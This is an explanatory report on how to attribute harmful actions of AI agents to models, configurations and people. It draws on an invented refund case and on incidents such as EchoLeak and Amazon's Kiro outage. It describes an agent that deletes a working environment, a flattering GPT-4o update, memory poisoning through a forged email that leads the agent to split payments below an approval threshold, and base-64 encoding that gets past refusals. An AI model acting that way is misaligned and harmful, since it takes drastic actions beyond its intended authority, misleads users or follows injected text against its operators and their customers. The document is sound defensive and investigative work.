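# Attributing the Actions of AI Agents to System Components, Decisions and People

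## How an agent comes to act, and who sets it up

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to send an email, run code or make a payment. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides whether to act on it, but an agent with a payment tool can move the money before anyone has looked. When an agent's action does harm, an organisation has to find out why it happened and who had a part in it, which is called attribution. This is hard because the model is one part of a larger system, and people in several departments, often in several companies, chose and configured the rest.

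The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight parts of a simple agent: the model, its instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, tools, the protocols that connect it to tools and other agents, controls, and logging. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, divides an agent into two parts, the model and a "harness" around it that determines what the model receives, what it can do and what carries over from one step to the next. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls much the same software "scaffolding". It is also called the orchestration layer, which describes its job better because it builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, applies rules and passes work to other agents.

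### One tool call, from goal to result

Suppose a retailer's refund agent is about to pay €480 into a bank account. The retailer is invented, but the design is ordinary enough that OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a refund agent among its examples.

A run starts when a person gives the agent a goal, such as refunding a customer. The orchestration layer then builds a much longer text, the prompt, around that request and sends it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software on the user's machine sends general instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, and a message explaining which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. It then adds any extra instructions from the configuration files, a note on the local environment, and finally the user's message. OpenAI's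 server arranges this material and adds a system message whose content OpenAI controls. Several parties have therefore written parts of the prompt before the agent opens any documents.

An agent's memory holds information that it stores in one run and reads in a later one. Designs differ in how the model receives that information. In the orchestration layer that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, memory goes into the system prompt at the start of a run, in the same block of text as the safety and policy rules. Anthropic instead offers memory as a tool, which the model calls when it needs a stored note. In either design, unless the software attaches a source to each note, the model has little beyond the wording to indicate where a note came from.

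The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. In the refund case, the request consists of the name of the payment tool, an amount and an account number, and no money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." For most tools, the company using the agent runs the operation in its own code, so its software can refuse the request before it is carried out. The model receives a description of the tool beforehand and the result afterwards, but never the code. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and controls whether the request is carried out. Several searches may take place before the company's software gets a response.

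Rules and permissions determine what happens in the gap. A permission is what a tool or account can technically do, and a credential such as a key or token usually grants it. A rule can let a call through, block it or hold it for a person to approve. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. Its specification says a human who can deny a call "SHOULD" always be in the loop, but this is only a recommendation, and the protocol doesn't prescribe how to involve that person. In practice, the company that sets up the agent decides whether anyone is asked to approve a call.

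These checks are easy to overestimate. A model may fail to follow a prompt that forbids it to use a tool, and IMDA advises organisations to block the tool through access controls instead. A real control can also cover less than its name suggests. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers fall outside the sandbox and must enforce their own limits. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also warns about systems that check a permission only once, at start-up, and then rely on the stored "allow" for every later call.

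If the payment request passes, the orchestration layer runs the tool, which sends a message to an external API, a service that another organisation runs and the agent calls over a network. Here, the retailer's payment provider runs the service. The provider receives an amount, an account number and a valid credential, but none of the text that led to the request. It makes the transfer and returns a confirmation.

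The orchestration layer adds this confirmation to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which produces another tool call or a closing message. One user request can set off hundreds of calls. When the conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so the text the model works from can differ considerably between an early call and a late one. The agent may also save information to memory, where it can influence a run weeks later. A trace is a time-ordered record of the inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and approvals, and it exists only if someone arranged to keep it.

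### The people behind the parts

Some agents can start other agents on their own, but a human typically designs and configures the system, as the Australian Signals Directorate observes. This usually takes more than one person.

The model provider trains the model, decides which versions to offer and may write part of the prompt. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, picks the model, writes instructions and connects tools, or buys a product from a supplier that has done some of this. Within the deployer, the owner of the permissions issues credentials and sets their limits. The user gives the agent a goal. A duty responder receives alerts and may be able to halt a run.

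The approver accepts or refuses particular actions, sometimes well in advance. IMDA describes the settings of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent: an approval to edit files lasts for one session, while an approval to run a shell command holds permanently for that project or command. A person's "yes" can therefore be much older than the action it lets through. (CodeBuddy does ask again when a command looks suspicious.)

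Decisions about an agent can be divided among several groups, even when it only drafts text. PwC Singapore built an agentic system that drafts sections of internal reports, and IMDA reproduces the firm's list of who is responsible for what. A use case owner confirms that the purpose is legitimate and that human oversight is in place. A technology risk team advises on controls and access rights. An in-house development group selects the model, designs the prompts, configures the tools and watches for model changes. Staff check the drafts before using them. An agent that spends money also needs at least a credential and a spending rule, and someone must be responsible for those.

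An agent's operating conditions are everything these people set or left in place that shaped what the agent could and would do. If nobody thought to add a spending limit, its absence is as much an operating condition as a limit somebody chose would be.

### The refund case

The invented retailer owes a customer €4,800, and its refund agent is responsible for paying it. Three weeks earlier, the agent received a forged email and saved a note to memory with a stranger's account number. When the refund falls due, the agent reads the note and sends the stranger ten payments of €480, one every two minutes.

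| Time | Event | Total paid to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | The agent saves the account number from the forged email | €0 |
| Minute 0 | First payment | €480 |
| Minutes 2, 4 and 6 | Three more payments | €1,920 |
| Minute 7 | An alert fires | €1,920 |
| Minutes 8 and 10 | Two more payments | €2,880 |
| Minute 11 | The duty supervisor opens the alert | €2,880 |
| Minutes 12, 14, 16 and 18 | The last four payments | €4,800 |

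The email is an example of prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* defines as untrusted text that enters an AI system and contains malicious content meant to override the system's instructions. Memory makes such an attack harder to recognise, because the email and the loss are three weeks apart and fall in different runs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists memory poisoning, the planting of false or malicious material in an agent's memory, as a separate attack route.

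The retailer required a person to approve any payment above €500. But the rule checked each payment separately, so a payment of €480 went through without approval, and so did another two minutes later. A single payment of €4,800 would have needed approval. This kind of control is conventional. In one of the levels of human involvement that IMDA describes, the agent operates and a human approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

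The payment credential behind the rule has no daily limit. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong whose payroll agent also appears in IMDA's case studies, does set a limit. Before each monthly run, its human resources director issues the agent a new credential that specifies which employee records it can reach and caps the consolidated transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against those terms and blocks anything outside them. Payroll is easier to cap than refunds because the company knows roughly what it will owe, but nothing in the retailer's set-up limits total refunds.

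Five people at the retailer had some part in the arrangement:

- The head of support approved the agent's purpose, which is paying refunds.
- A platform engineer was responsible for the model version and the memory settings.
- The finance systems owner was responsible for the payment credential.
- A risk reviewer was responsible for the approval rule.
- The duty supervisor was responsible for responding to alerts during the run.

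The model provider and the payment provider are outside the company. No approver looked at any of the ten payments in the run, because none exceeded €500.

Nobody on the list decided to pay a stranger. The memory returned the note it held, the rule allowed payments under its threshold, and the credential worked. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an incident can arise from the way an agent's components interact, even when every component performs as expected. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario in which several agents jointly approve payments or update records, an error occurs, and investigators struggle to tell which component or design choice caused it. Asking "who is to blame?" combines several matters that need different evidence, so it is better to ask four narrower questions.

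1. What caused the action? The forged note, the model's choice to pay in instalments, the rule and the unlimited credential are all candidates. A trace shows the order in which things happened. Finding out which of them made a difference takes more, such as running the task again with one part changed.

2. Under whose authority did the agent act? The credential was valid and the head of support had approved the paying of refunds, but neither fact establishes that anyone had authorised a payment to this account. The answer lies in the delegations that connect a person to the account that paid, and in whether the agent was using a user's permissions or an identity of its own.

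3. Who decided the operating conditions? The payments took eighteen minutes, but the decisions behind them are older, and a trace of the run may contain none of them. Configuration histories, change requests and sign-offs are better places to look. For the missing daily limit there may be no document at all, only a person whose job it was to consider one.

4. Who could have interrupted the action? The alert log gives minute 7 and minute 11, with four payments still to come when the supervisor opened the alert. It does not settle whether the supervisor could tell from the alert that the account was wrong, or had the access needed to stop the agent.

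## Why a record about the model alone is incomplete

Suppose the retailer opens an incident file on the ten payments and enters three things: the name and version of the model, the text it received, and the payment requests it produced. This is a model-centred record. Everything in it may be accurate, but most of the system is missing. The argument that such a record can't explain the loss has three premises:

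1. An incident record should explain an action and help prevent a repeat.
2. An agent's action depends on its operating conditions as well as on its model.
3. A model-centred record omits those conditions.

Whether the first premise holds depends on what the record is for. Public incident databases mostly hold high-level information, which Ezell and colleagues consider good enough for broad classifications and trends. A count of AI incidents by industry doesn't need the retailer's credential settings. Pustozerova and colleagues find that the precise goal of incident reporting remains undefined. Possible goals include documenting an incident, reproducing it, supporting an audit or a liability claim, and identifying new attackers. For regulators, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning, accountability, timely corrective measures and public trust.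 Corrective measures require an explanation, because someone has to know what to change. So the premise is sound for an internal investigation or a regulator's inquiry, but too strong for a database that only tracks trends.

The refund case offers an easy test of the second premise. Suppose the model and the forged note stay the same, but the credential has a daily limit of €1,000. The third payment would take the day's total to €1,440, so the payment provider would refuse it and the loss would stop at €960. The model's outputs would be identical up to that point. The Commission's draft guidance treats a malfunction as a cause when the harm would not have taken the form it did without it. If the same test applies to operating conditions, the missing limit is a cause of most of the loss. Operating conditions can also change what the agent produces. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent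 that usually bases its recommendations on a customer's order history, but sometimes gives generic advice because a rate limit blocks the lookup.

The third premise is true almost by definition, but slightly overstated. A complete copy of the model's input would contain the saved note with the stranger's account number, but it wouldn't show that the number came from a forged email. It also wouldn't show that the credential had no limit, how the software applied the approval rule, or the alert at minute 7, all of which are outside the model.

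### Three kinds of cause and the evidence for each

Ezell and colleagues borrow their method from accident investigation. In aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, its preconditions, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Ezell and colleagues' framework for agents has three categories.

System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. The company said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined badly. A month later, a modified system prompt caused xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Scaffolding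 can also fail, as when a security scanner misses an injected instruction.

Contextual factors are specific to a deployment. The framework divides them into task definition, tools and information. A task may be vague or conflict with other instructions. A tool may be unavailable, faulty, insecure or hard for the agent to monitor, and an agent may have more access than its task needs. Information may be missing, of poor quality or planted by an attacker.

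Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled what it had. The framework sorts them by four functions that an agent performs in sequence, and illustrates them with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a web application:

- Observation: the assistant overlooks an existing endpoint and plans a duplicate.
- Understanding: it misunderstands subscriptions and never writes the code for recurring billing.
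- Decision-making: it builds its own form for card details although safer ready-made components exist.
- Action execution: it leaves out error handling.

Ezell and colleagues describe these errors in psychological terms, but they apply the terms only to observable flaws in outputs and behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind. The errors come closest to the harm and arise from factors in the other two categories. When it is unclear whether a factor belongs to the system or the context, they advise choosing whichever category helps to find a fix.

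In the refund case, the forged email (insecure information) and the unlimited credential (excessive access) are contextual factors. The approval rule that checked payments one at a time is weak scaffolding, which is a system factor. Mistaking the saved note for the customer's real account details is an error of understanding. All of these are hypotheses at first, and the framework links each category to the information that could test it.

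That information comes from activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools. Change logs help to test only system factors, and tool details help to test only contextual ones. The model's reasoning traces (the text it generates while working towards an answer), its responses and the timestamps help to test all three categories. An investigator with a record about the model alone could therefore make a fair case that the model misunderstood the note, but could not examine the credential. Even the reasoning trace is imperfect evidence, because the stated reasoning does not always match the process that led to the action.

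Ezell and colleagues propose that, by default, a report include only the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, redacted logs, and each tool's version, functions and access requirements. Developers and deployers would keep more detailed material for investigators who request it, including how the agent gained access to a tool and what state the tool was in before and after. For the retailer's payment tool, the report would list a key as an access requirement, and the retained material would show whose key the agent used.

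The worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public information suggests that factors in all three categories contributed, but it doesn't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognized them and followed them anyway. These two faults probably need different repairs.

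One worked case is weak evidence that two investigators would classify the same incident the same way. The framework also covers people less fully than the aviation scheme that inspired it. Its detailed list of factors has no entry for a supervisor who opens an alert four minutes late, or for a team in which nobody considered a spending limit.

### What attacks add to the record

Pustozerova and colleagues compiled a longer list of things to document, with input from 23 experts from universities and industry. Several of their additions are closely relevant to the refund case.

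One proposed record covers everything the agent reads from and writes to memory, including the origin of any outside data. It would connect the retailer's payments to an email that arrived three weeks earlier. Another proposal is to document autonomy twice, as the design allowed it and as the agent exercised it. The retailer officially required a person to be involved in large payments, but the agent paid out €4,800 alone, which a record of the design would not have shown.

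They treat tools the same way, separating those available to the agent from those it used, and recording the arguments it passed and the responses it received. They compare this to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. They would also record the identity behind each tool call, whether a user's or the agent's own, and the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task. When several agents work together, the same list covers their messages and the difference between the planned arrangement of agents and the one that ran.

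Pustozerova and colleagues cover only security incidents because security reports serve a different purpose from safety reports. Security work protects a system from malicious outsiders, and the harmed party is usually the operator, whereas safety work protects outsiders from the system. A security report therefore needs more information about the attacker. The refund case is a security incident because someone forged an email and the retailer lost money. If an employee had instead mistyped the account number into the agent's memory, there would be no attacker, but an investigator would still need the memory writes, the credential and the approval rule. Pustozerova and colleagues accept that their description of the agent could also serve for safety incidents. They describe Ezell and colleagues' framework as one for non-security incidents, which is hard to reconcile with EchoLeak.

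The list is based on expert judgement, and its compilers call it preliminary. They leave open which elements should be mandatory and how to document autonomy.

### What existing forms can hold

Two public databases have entries on a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that involved Amazon's coding agent Kiro. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives a short description, the date, the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties, and the AI systems involved. It also has machine-generated fields for the risk category, the stage of the system's life, whether the outcome was intentional, and the "entity" presented as the main cause. The entry links to five reports: three news articles, Amazon's rebuttal, and a developer's blog post, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026). The entry contains no logs or configuration records.

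The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that draws on news articles. One entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), consists of an AI-generated summary and labels for industry, affected stakeholders, type of harm, business function and the AI system's task. The task label is "Content generation", which is an odd description of an agent that reportedly deleted a working environment.

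The EU's form for regulators is the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, it has five sections, beginning with administrative information and system data. The administrative fields include the receiving authority, the dates of the report and the incident, the time of detection, and whether the report is initial or final.

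The table sets the refund case against these fields and against the longer list from Pustozerova and colleagues.

| Fact | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | EU template, administrative fields | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten payments of €480 | Free text | Free text | Date only | Tool calls, with arguments and responses |
| Note saved from a forged email | Free text | Free text | No | Data writes and provenance |
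| Credential with no daily limit | Free text | Free text | No | Permissions and tokens, but no field for spending limits |
| Rule that checked each payment separately | Free text | Free text | No | Autonomy by design and in practice |
| Alert at minute 7, opened at minute 11 | Free text | Free text | One detection time | No |
| People who chose the settings | Organisations named; people in free text | Free text | No | Only whoever started the task |

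Free text can hold any fact, but only if the person writing the entry knows it. This severely limits databases built on news coverage, because a reporter is unlikely to find out how a credential was configured. With a dedicated field, an investigator must either find the answer or leave a visible gap. Even the longest list of fields has none for the alert or for the people who set the limits, so an organisation would have to add those itself.

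### What EU law requires

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Pustozerova and colleagues say it applies from 2 August 2026. However, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has deferred the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as machinery.

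An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report the incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a critical infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement of EU law. The first report may be incomplete. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider. The European Commission interprets this as within 24 hours. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's obligations.

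A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the retailer would probably not have to report the incident. The duty to report also applies only when harm occurs, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, so it does not cover a hijacked agent that somebody stops before it causes harm.

The duty to investigate covers more than the model. A provider must assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include configuration changes and modified log files. For a system under this duty, even a sensible change, such as adding a daily limit on the evening of the loss, could count. But the guidance doesn't mention memory or permissions, so an investigator has to know to look for them.

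The Act sets separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalised on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply, and its Commitment 9 covers incident reporting. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025.

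Ezell and colleagues quote the code's third draft, which called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". For the refund loss, a provider following that wording would work backwards from the outputs to the prompt and the forged note. The missing daily limit did not contribute to any output, and an absence is hardly an event in a chain, so the provider could follow the draft and never mention that the limit was missing.

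### The Kiro dispute

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours. It said engineers had let Amazon's AI agent Kiro make changes, and the agent determined it should "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called the event "extremely limited" and attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the staff member had "broader permissions than expected".

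These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. The newspaper's sources described what the agent did. Amazon described the access that made it possible and, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observes, neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Both accounts would be true if an engineer's role carried more access than anyone intended and the agent used that access to carry out a drastic repair. In that case, either a less drastic repair or a role with less access would have prevented the outage.

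Amazon's best argument is that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. This is right about access, since a role that permits deletion permits it whether a person or an agent sends the command. But Amazon also made the stronger claim that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". Supporting that claim would require some reason to think that an engineer with the same task and role would have deleted the environment too. Amazon's statement includes no such reason, and the anonymous accounts don't show that an engineer wouldn't have deleted it. The task, the approval settings and a trace of the run would be much better evidence than either the statement or the accounts.

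The AI Incident Database entry nevertheless lists "AI" as the main cause, though the field records only which entity is *presented* as the main cause. The OECD's entry mentions Amazon's explanation but classes the event as a malfunction of the AI system. Amazon would presumably have entered "user". Each label leaves out something relevant, and "user" is particularly vague. It could mean the engineer who ran Kiro, whoever configured the role, or whoever had left production access without compulsory review by a second engineer. Amazon introduced that review afterwards, and it reduces the risk whichever label is used.

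The label can also have legal consequences. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a system would not count as the cause of an incident that is due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider of a high-risk system that classifies an event as user error could therefore argue that it need not report it. The Kiro outage would hardly qualify as a serious incident, but a provider facing a worse outage would have a reason to choose the label with the reporting duty in mind.

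A second Amazon case fits the two labels even less well. After several outages on its retail website in March 2026, Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI tools. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the company's blog post, which said that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice" that an agent drew from an out-of-date internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon also said publicly that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon's statements thus describe an old document, an agent's inference, an engineer's decision and a weak safeguard, and a record that allows only one cause would omit three of them.

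A better record would have separate fields for what the agent did or advised, which permission allowed the change, what access the organisation had meant to give, and what review the change required. Amazon and the newspaper's sources could then have disagreed only about the entry for the deletion.

### Two objections

The first objection, that the model's dispositions still explain much of what an agent does, is correct. A record that left out the model would be as one-sided as a record of the model alone. Two models can act differently under similar conditions, and a model that questioned an account number of unknown origin could have saved the retailer €4,800. Some weaknesses also remain whoever deploys the model. Ezell and colleagues cite systems that normally refuse harmful requests but comply when the requests are encoded in base-64, a way of writing data as plain characters. A retailer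 can't fix that weakness, and the provider may discover it only if many records list the same model version.

But a disposition is a tendency across situations, so nobody can infer one from records that omit the situations. Ezell and colleagues relay an example of two accidents with the same autonomous vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. The harms were similar, and on a form without context, both accidents might be attributed to the same technical cause. The objection is also of little use to a deployer the day after a loss, because the deployer can limit a credential but can't retrain the model.

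The second objection is that full logs take up storage and contain personal data, and that companies are unsure what liability they take on by documenting an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues worry that the administrative burden could be heavy enough to cause failures itself. They also describe an attacker who targets a system because its operator must report incidents, hoping the report will disclose confidential information.

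Much of this cost comes from complete logs of prompts and reasoning. The facts that matter most in the refund case would fit in a short record: one credential setting, the text of one rule, the origin of one note and two times from an alert log. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer where an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. On the fear of blame, Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where mandatory reporting is combined with de-identified reports and non-punitive treatment of the people who file them.

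A good explanation is hard to reconcile with privacy. For standardised reports, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend coarse categories over narrative text, because a narrative can expose people and companies. The Kiro entry suggests how much a category as coarse as "AI or user" can hide. Letting the reporter select several causes would help, but Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a rare combination of categories can identify the company behind a report. The public database may therefore have to hold a less precise version than the one investigators keep.

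## What caused the action

Causal attribution means finding the components or events that made a difference to an action. A trace may contain hundreds of entries before the refund agent's first payment to the stranger, and most of them made no difference to the payment.

The usual starting point is the but-for test, which lawyers also use. Under this test, an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. An investigator can often apply the test to a software agent by restoring the starting conditions, changing one of them and seeing what happens. Nobody can rerun a car accident this way, so applying the test to one always involves some guesswork.

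### Replaying the run

A single rerun proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent pays the right customer after the investigator deletes the saved note, the deletion may have made the difference, or the model may just have made another choice that time. The investigator therefore compares frequencies:

1. Restore the agent's state just before the first payment, with the same model version, prompt, memory and tools. Replace the payment tool with a dummy that returns a confirmation but moves no money.
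2. Run the agent many times without changing anything, and count how often it pays the wrong account.
3. Change one component, keep everything else fixed, and run the agent the same number of times.
4. Subtract the second frequency from the first.

In symbols, the effect of a component on the action is

P(A | h, x) − P(A | h, x′)

where A is the action, h is the recorded history up to the point where the replay starts, x is the component as it was, and x′ is its replacement.

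Suppose the retailer tests three changes with 100 runs each. The counts below are invented. The average loss assumes that nobody stops the payments and that the agent tries to send the full €4,800 in every run with a wrong payment.

| Condition | Runs that try to pay the wrong account | Most a run can lose | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 60 | €4,800 | €2,880 |
| Memory note removed | 2 | €4,800 | €96 |
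| Another model | 35 | €4,800 | €1,680 |
| Cumulative limit of €500 | 60 | €480 | €288 |

Removing the note lowers the frequency by 58 percentage points, and swapping the model lowers it by 25. With 100 runs per condition, the 95% margins of error are roughly 10 and 13 points respectively, so both effects are unlikely to be due to chance. With ten runs per condition, the margin for the model swap would be about 42 points, too wide to tell whether the swap had any effect.

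These differences add up to 83 points, more than the 60 there are to explain, because a wrong payment can depend on both the note and the model. They therefore can't be read as shares of blame. The model's figure also depends on the replacement, since a more careful one might have cut the count to 10 and a more careless one might have raised it.

The frequencies describe what tends to happen, whereas the retailer wants to know about one loss. They do give a minimum probability that a factor was a but-for cause of that loss. If 60% of runs pay the wrong account with the note and 2% without it, at least 58 of every 60 paying runs would have gone differently without the note, so the note was almost certainly a but-for cause of the actual payments. For the model, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 25 of 60, or 42%.

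The cumulative limit has no effect on what the agent tries to do, but it blocks the second payment, so no run loses more than €480. It therefore ranks last when measured by the number of attempts, but close to the note and well ahead of the model when measured by average loss. Because the causes of the attempt differ from the causes of the size of the loss, a finding about "the cause" is ambiguous unless it specifies which one it explains.

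### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose the customer's file also contains a forged bank letter with the stranger's account number. If the investigator deletes only the note, the agent takes the number from the letter and still pays the wrong account in 60 runs. Deleting only the letter gives the same result. Deleting both reduces the count to 2 runs. The but-for test therefore wrongly implies that neither forgery caused the payment.

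Pre-emption is a related problem. Suppose the agent opens the letter only when its memory holds no account number. In the actual run, it found the note and never opened the letter. Deleting the note still leaves 60 wrong payments, because the agent then opens the letter. By this test, the note is not a cause, even though it supplied the account number.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation for such cases, published in its best-known form in 2005. They describe a situation using variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others. For an event to be an actual cause of an outcome, both must have occurred, and changing the event must change the outcome when some other variables are held at chosen values. To ensure that the chosen values alone don't explain the change, the outcome must still occur under them when the event is left in place,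 even if other parts of the process are reset to what they actually were. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts.

The equation for the two sufficient causes is that the agent pays if the note or the letter is present. If an investigator holds the letter absent, the payment depends on the note, so the note is a cause. The same reasoning makes the letter a cause. Halpern's 2015 revision lets an investigator hold other variables only at their actual values, so the note and the letter together are the cause, and each is part of it.

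Pre-emption needs one more variable, whether the agent opened the letter, and its actual value is "no". Deleting the note while holding this variable at "no" prevents the payment, so the note is a cause. The letter matters only if the note is deleted first. In that scenario, resetting "opened" to "no" prevents the payment even with the letter in the file, so the letter fails the further condition.

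Investigators can apply both treatments by replaying the agent's run. For two sufficient causes, the investigator removes both items and then restores each one alone. For pre-emption, the investigator blocks the agent from opening the letter and then deletes the note. This second test requires a trace that shows which files the agent opened, and the investigator must think to include opening the letter as a variable. An investigator who records only that both forgeries existed will treat the unopened letter as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's equations are deterministic, but an agent may act differently from run to run, so the investigator must replace each "pays" or "does not pay" with how often the agent pays over many runs.

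When features interact, the but-for test identifies too many causes. In the refund case, the per-payment approval rule worked as specified, and no instruction prohibited instalments. The outcome to explain is that more than €500 leaves the company without a person's approval. If all 60 wrong runs use instalments, this outcome occurs in 60 runs out of 100 when the agent can pay in instalments and the rule checks each payment separately. It occurs in none if the agent must pay in one sum or the rule adds payments together. The interaction effect is the count with both features, minus the counts with each alone, plus the count with neither: 60 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 60. The combination accounts for the entire effect, so calling either part defective would misdescribe the cause.

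Such cases are common enough to matter. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 traces of multi-agent systems, in which coordination breakdowns and poor system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. But testing every combination of component states soon becomes impractical. Ten components with two possible states each have 1,024 combinations, which would take 102,400 runs at 100 runs per combination, so an investigator needs the trace to decide which few to test.

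### Automatic attribution

Reading traces is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, set the standard task. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and a method must identify the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. This is a but-for test on steps, though experts chose the benchmark's answers by judgement, without rerunning anything.

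In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the agents, and the logs average about nine steps. The other 58 runs come from a hand-built system, and their logs average about 52 steps. Three works from 2026 show how much methods have improved.

Liao and colleagues work out which steps used information from which others, trace backwards from the wrong answer, and select up to four candidate steps. A model then judges whether fixing each candidate would have made the run succeed. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) pick out steps linked by handoffs between agents or by repeated content, and show the model only those steps in detail. They also give the model the task's correct answer, which Liao and colleagues withhold. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompt recent frontier models.

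| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt, 2025 method | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Tracing how errors spread, GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Selecting linked steps, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.5% | 32.8% | 71.4% | 52.4% |
| Selecting linked steps, GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.1% | 29.3% | 68.3% | 54.8% |
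| Plain prompting, best model for each score | 82.1% | 39.3% | 66.7% | 52.4% |

Claude Opus 5 got the 82.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 the 39.3%. Both scores appear to come from a test set of only 28 hand-built logs, each worth 3.6 points, so they are weak evidence that plain prompting beats the other methods. There is clearer evidence that models usually name the right agent, but find the exact step about half the time in short logs and about a third of the time in long ones. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose traces average 156 steps, the best result that Luo and colleagues report is 23.6%, or 36.2% if answers within five steps of the correct one count. Identifying the agent would not help the retailer, which has only one.

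Zheng and colleagues also suggest that some models contain more information about the error than their answers show. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise the failing step. On the short logs, a probe of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found 47.6% of the failing steps, while the best prompt found 14.3%. Part of this gap may come from training, because only the probe was trained on labelled failures.

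Some methods score much higher, but on planted errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error, so the cause is known. *AgenTracer* labels failures in a similar way, with counterfactual replays and planted faults. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small text classifier that found the exact step in 90.9% of the planted failures they tested, but in 27.1% of natural failures from another benchmark.

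The classifier had only 218 natural failures to train on, compared with 6,257 planted ones, which may explain part of the drop. But it still scored 86.8% on planted errors after Duan and colleagues removed the task queries and masked the content words, so it was probably detecting superficial traces of the injection. On agent frameworks absent from its training data, it scored 49.0%, slightly less than a rule that always picks the last step would score.

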